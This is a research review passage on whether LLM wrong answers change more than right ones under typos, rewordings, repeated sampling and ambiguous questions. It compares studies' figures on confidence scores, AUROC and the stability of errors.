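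## Whether wrong answers change more than right ones

Theory suggests that wrong answers lose more probability than right ones when the input is altered, but few studies measure this loss directly. More studies count how often the answer changes, which is a cruder test because an answer's probability can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without the answer changing.

### Typos and missing accents in French

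In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) altered French questions the way hurried typists do, by dropping apostrophes, removing accents, or replacing letters with neighboring ones on the keyboard. In the heavily altered versions, about 5% of words had lost an apostrophe, or about 10% had one of the other changes. French-speaking annotators checked a sample to confirm that the correct answers still held.

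Six open models, three each from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, answered 3,360 test questions from seven tasks, including reading comprehension and mathematics. The heavy alterations lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The paper also gives the share of answers that changed and the share that went from right to wrong, so one can work out how often each group changed:

| Model | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed | Errors with raw confidence of 0.8 or more |
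|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6% | 9.5% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.4% | 10.3% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9% | 11.1% | 14% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.5% | 16.5% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% | 13.3% | 73% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.4% | 12.6% | 78% |

Wrong answers changed about two to four times as often as right ones, as the theory predicts, but at least 83% of each model's wrong answers stayed the same. With these figures, the earlier formula for a score that only records whether an answer changed gives AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.55, barely better than chance. Yu and colleagues compare the original question with one altered version at a time, so using more versions would probably catch more errors.

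They also looked at which right answers became wrong. They divided the right answers into quarters by margin, the gap between the two highest probabilities on the original question. For five of the six models, 83% to 94% of the answers that became wrong came from the quarter with the smallest margins (63% for Gemma-3-4B). For Qwen3-32B, this means about 11% of the answers in that quarter became wrong, compared with about 0.25% of the others.

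This makes part of the signal redundant. If the top two probabilities differ by a margin $d$, the higher one can't exceed $(1+d)/2$, so an answer with a margin of 0.1 has a raw confidence of at most 0.55. It already ranks near the bottom by raw confidence, and seeing it change on an altered question adds little. Averaging adds information when two answers have the same raw confidence but react differently to the alterations.

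Yu and colleagues don't give the margins of the wrong answers that changed, so we can't tell how many had high confidence, but probably few did. The share of all answers that were wrong with a confidence of at least 0.8 rose from 7.7% to 8.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 16.6% to 16.9% for Gemma-3-27B, and no model's share fell by more than 1.2 points. If typos often changed confident wrong answers, this share should have fallen more, unless new confident errors replaced them.

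### Reworded mathematics problems

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions from four benchmarks. They used two automatic checks to discard rewordings that changed the meaning. People then reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining question pairs and judged that 92% to 98% had the same meaning, depending on the benchmark.

Accuracy usually changed by less than five points, even though many answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For one model, replacing the original answer with the most common answer across all wordings changed the grade on 23% of the questions but left overall accuracy unchanged.

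We can estimate how often right and wrong answers changed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-4.1's grade changed on 3.09% of the problems, and its accuracy fell by 0.41 percentage points. If every change was between right and wrong, 1.75% of the problems went from right to wrong and 1.34% went from wrong to right. GPT-4.1 originally solved 94% of the problems, so it lost about 2% of its right answers and corrected about 22% of its wrong ones.

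The same calculation gives a higher rate of change for wrong answers than for right ones with all 13 models. Between 2% and 16% of right answers became wrong, and between 12% and 37% of wrong answers became right. The second range may understate how often wrong answers changed, because some may have changed to other wrong answers.

These results support the premise better than the French results do. Pooling several rewordings gives a wrong answer more chances to change, and models that can solve most school problems may make many of their errors by accident. Still, more than 60% of each model's wrong answers stayed wrong. The strongest models each made about 60 errors or fewer, so their percentages are imprecise. All 13 models are also more than a year old.

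### An audit of apparent failures

Metamorphic testing is a way to find software faults without knowing the correct outputs. A tester alters an input, and a rule specifies whether and how the output should change. For example, paraphrasing a film review shouldn't change its sentiment score. If the output breaks the rule, the tester counts a violation.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, applied 36 such rules to three models, including a 2023 version of GPT-4, in about 560,000 tests. They also had the correct answers to the original questions. From their rounded figures, violations occurred in about 17% of tests when the original answer was right and 27% when it was wrong. But most of this difference disappears within each task:

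| Task | Violations when the original answer was right | Violations when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 12% | 13% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 18% | 21% |
| Rating sentiment | 27% | 28% |
| Naming the relation between two things in a text | 31% | 34% |

In the last task, 87% of the models' original answers were wrong, and the models broke the rules most often. Combining the tasks therefore makes wrong answers look much less stable than right ones, even though they are only slightly less stable within any one task. A test of averaged confidence that pools easy and hard tasks could be similarly misleading, because a score can do well by being lower on the hard task, even if it doesn't separate wrong answers from right ones within that task.

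These figures are only a rough measure of stability, because some of the rules require the answer to change, for example after someone adds a negation. The model violates such a rule when its answer stays the same.

Cho and colleagues checked 967 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an alteration that changed the input too much or too little. One misspelling turned a question about the capital of Chile into a question about its "apitpul". (The rewordings that Yang and colleagues collected from small models had a similar problem.)

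Other false alarms came from comparing free-text answers. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms happened because the software didn't recognize two ways of saying "unknown" as equivalent. In the relation task, 24% happened because the model gave two different but valid answers, such as "son" and "successor" for how Charles II was related to Charles I. Comparing the probability of one fixed option avoids these problems, but it doesn't help if the alteration damaged the question.

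Even a real fault doesn't mean the original answer was wrong, because the mistake may be in the answer to the altered input. The original answer was right in about half of all violations.

Some violations also came from the randomness of the models. Cho and colleagues repeated 99,099 failed tests nine more times with the same inputs, and only 28% failed in all ten runs. If a study compares one answer to the original input with one answer to a rewording, sampling noise can therefore look like sensitivity to wording.

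### Errors that repeat

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 100 general-knowledge questions and stated their confidence, then answered every question three more times. After a manual check of the answer key, DeepSeek had nine errors and Sonnet had eight. DeepSeek repeated four of its errors in all three extra answers, and Sonnet repeated two.

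Agreement with the extra answers had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, well below the 0.956 and 0.937 for the confidence stated with the original answer. This experiment repeated each question in the same words, so rewording might have changed some of the six stable errors. That seems unlikely where the model has learned a false fact, as it may have when it gave the wrong origin for the ambulance.

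In the same study, paraphrasing the request for a confidence improved DeepSeek's ranking and worsened Sonnet's, with every question and answer kept fixed. Asking Sonnet for the probability that the answer was wrong, and subtracting it from one, hurt its ranking more, lowering its AUROC from 0.959 to 0.909.

DeepSeek's 9 wrong and 90 right answers make 810 pairs, so its gain of 0.024 in AUROC amounts to about 19 pairs. A single wrong answer whose confidence fell below that of 19 more right answers would produce this gain.

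Some apparently stable errors are mistakes in the answer key. Before the manual check, DeepSeek seemed to have 14 errors, but four of those answers were right and one question had a disputed answer. Sonnet seemed to have 12, but three of those answers were right and one was to the same disputed question. For one question, the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, and the model had correctly said eight. A good confidence score should rank such an answer high, but with an uncorrected key, that high rank would lower the score's measured performance.

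Reasoning before answering may make errors more repetitive. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing their weights. Each model answered every problem eight times. Althoubi then calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical.

On a set of competition mathematics problems, this happened 51% of the time for the smaller model with reasoning and 38% without. The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered two models and five benchmarks. Reasoning also reduced the number of errors, so the remaining ones might have come from harder problems. But the rate was still higher in all nine comparisons that had enough problems the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without.

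Althoubi also describes earlier work by Tan and colleagues, who sampled 15 answers per question. A disagreement score found errors with an AUROC of 0.88 when the samples varied, but only 0.46 when every sample repeated the same error. This is almost true by definition, since the score has nothing to measure when all the answers agree. Averaged confidence may still help if it is lower for a repeated error than for a typical right answer.

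The level of confidence can also be misleading. For the smaller Qwen3 model, final answers with a higher probability were more likely to be correct when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on.

Whether an error is stable also depends on how the input is altered. Althoubi cites a test by Ding in which shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29. Some of the agreement between samples therefore came from a bias toward certain option positions, which repeating the question unchanged wouldn't reveal.

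Different models may also share errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all missed the same six of 46 difficult science questions. This result, which the paper treats as exploratory, suggests that a second model wouldn't expose every error that one model repeats.

### Ambiguous questions

Some answers vary because the question has more than one reading or more than one right answer. For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Nakov and Panov (2026) wrote three versions of each of 539 questions. The first has a single right answer. The second, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," accepts any of several answers. The third leaves out so much context that the model would have to ask what the user means.

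The five models they tested asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of the ambiguous questions, and three of them never did. Goloburda and colleagues count any definite answer to an ambiguous question as an error. They compared 16 confidence scores, and these are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Score | Clear questions | Clear and ambiguous questions mixed | Questions with several right answers |
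|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.796 | 0.770 | 0.789 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.727 |
| Probability combined with similarity in meaning | 0.872 | 0.834 | 0.763 |

On a related measure of how well a score ranks errors, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, the answer's probability got 0.58 on clear questions and 0.44 on a mixture of clear and ambiguous ones, averaged over the five models. The result for GPT-4.1's stated confidence fell from 0.86 to 0.31. Averaged over the models, all 16 scores ranked errors worse when ambiguous questions were included.

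The table's columns cover different sets of errors. Llama made 169 errors on the clear questions, and the mixture also counts 520 definite answers to ambiguous questions as errors, about three-quarters of the total. The lower AUROC therefore mostly reflects how hard it is to tell an answer to an ambiguous question from a right answer to a clear one. When a question is ambiguous, a model often picks one reading and answers with high confidence.

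None of the 16 scores averages over rewordings. Any benefit from averaging would depend on whether the rewordings bring out different readings. Suppose someone asks who won the 2023 World Cup. Spain won in women's football, South Africa in rugby and Australia in men's cricket. If a model gives "Spain" a probability of 0.8 on the original wording and 0.3 on a rewording that sounds more like rugby, the average is 0.55. The drop is a good reason to ask which sport the user means, but it isn't evidence that "Spain" is wrong. If every rewording is as vague as the original, the model may choose football each time and the average will stay high.

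Questions with several right answers cause the opposite problem. If a model splits its probability evenly among five desert animals, each gets about 0.2, and averaging over rewordings won't raise it. A right answer then ranks below an error with a confidence of 0.6. Adding up the probabilities of all the valid answers would fix this, but it requires knowing which answers are valid.

### Three kinds of error

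These results suggest dividing errors by cause. An error near a decision boundary depends on details of the input, so small changes often produce a different answer. Averaging lowers the confidence in such an error, which is most useful if the original input happened to produce a high probability. A systematic error appears in nearly every perturbed version of the input, so averaging can't reveal it. When a question is ambiguous, a low average signals the ambiguity, whether or not the model gave the answer the user wanted.

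| Cause of the error | Effect of averaging | Evidence on how common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Near a decision boundary | Lowers confidence in the error | 9–17% of errors changed with heavy French typos; 12–37% became right over several wordings of school mathematics problems |
| Systematic | Leaves confidence in the error high | 4 of 9 DeepSeek errors and 2 of 8 Sonnet errors recurred in all three extra answers |
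| Ambiguous question | May lower confidence in any answer to it | No estimate for ordinary questions; one disputed question among 100 in the self-reported confidence study |

No study here sorts a single set of errors into all three groups, and the percentages come from different models and tasks, so there is no reason to expect them to add up to 100%. The groups can also overlap, since a model may be close to the boundary between two readings of an ambiguous question.

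The other 83% to 91% of errors in the French results were not necessarily systematic, because a single altered version is a weak test. An answer that stays the same may also lose confidence. For models that answer questions about images, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, found that deliberately chosen changes to the image can change how answers rank by confidence without changing any of the answers. Counting changed answers can therefore miss differences that averaged confidence would pick up. Ordinary alterations might not produce such differences, and measuring them would require comparing how much probability right and wrong answers lose when they start with the same raw confidence.
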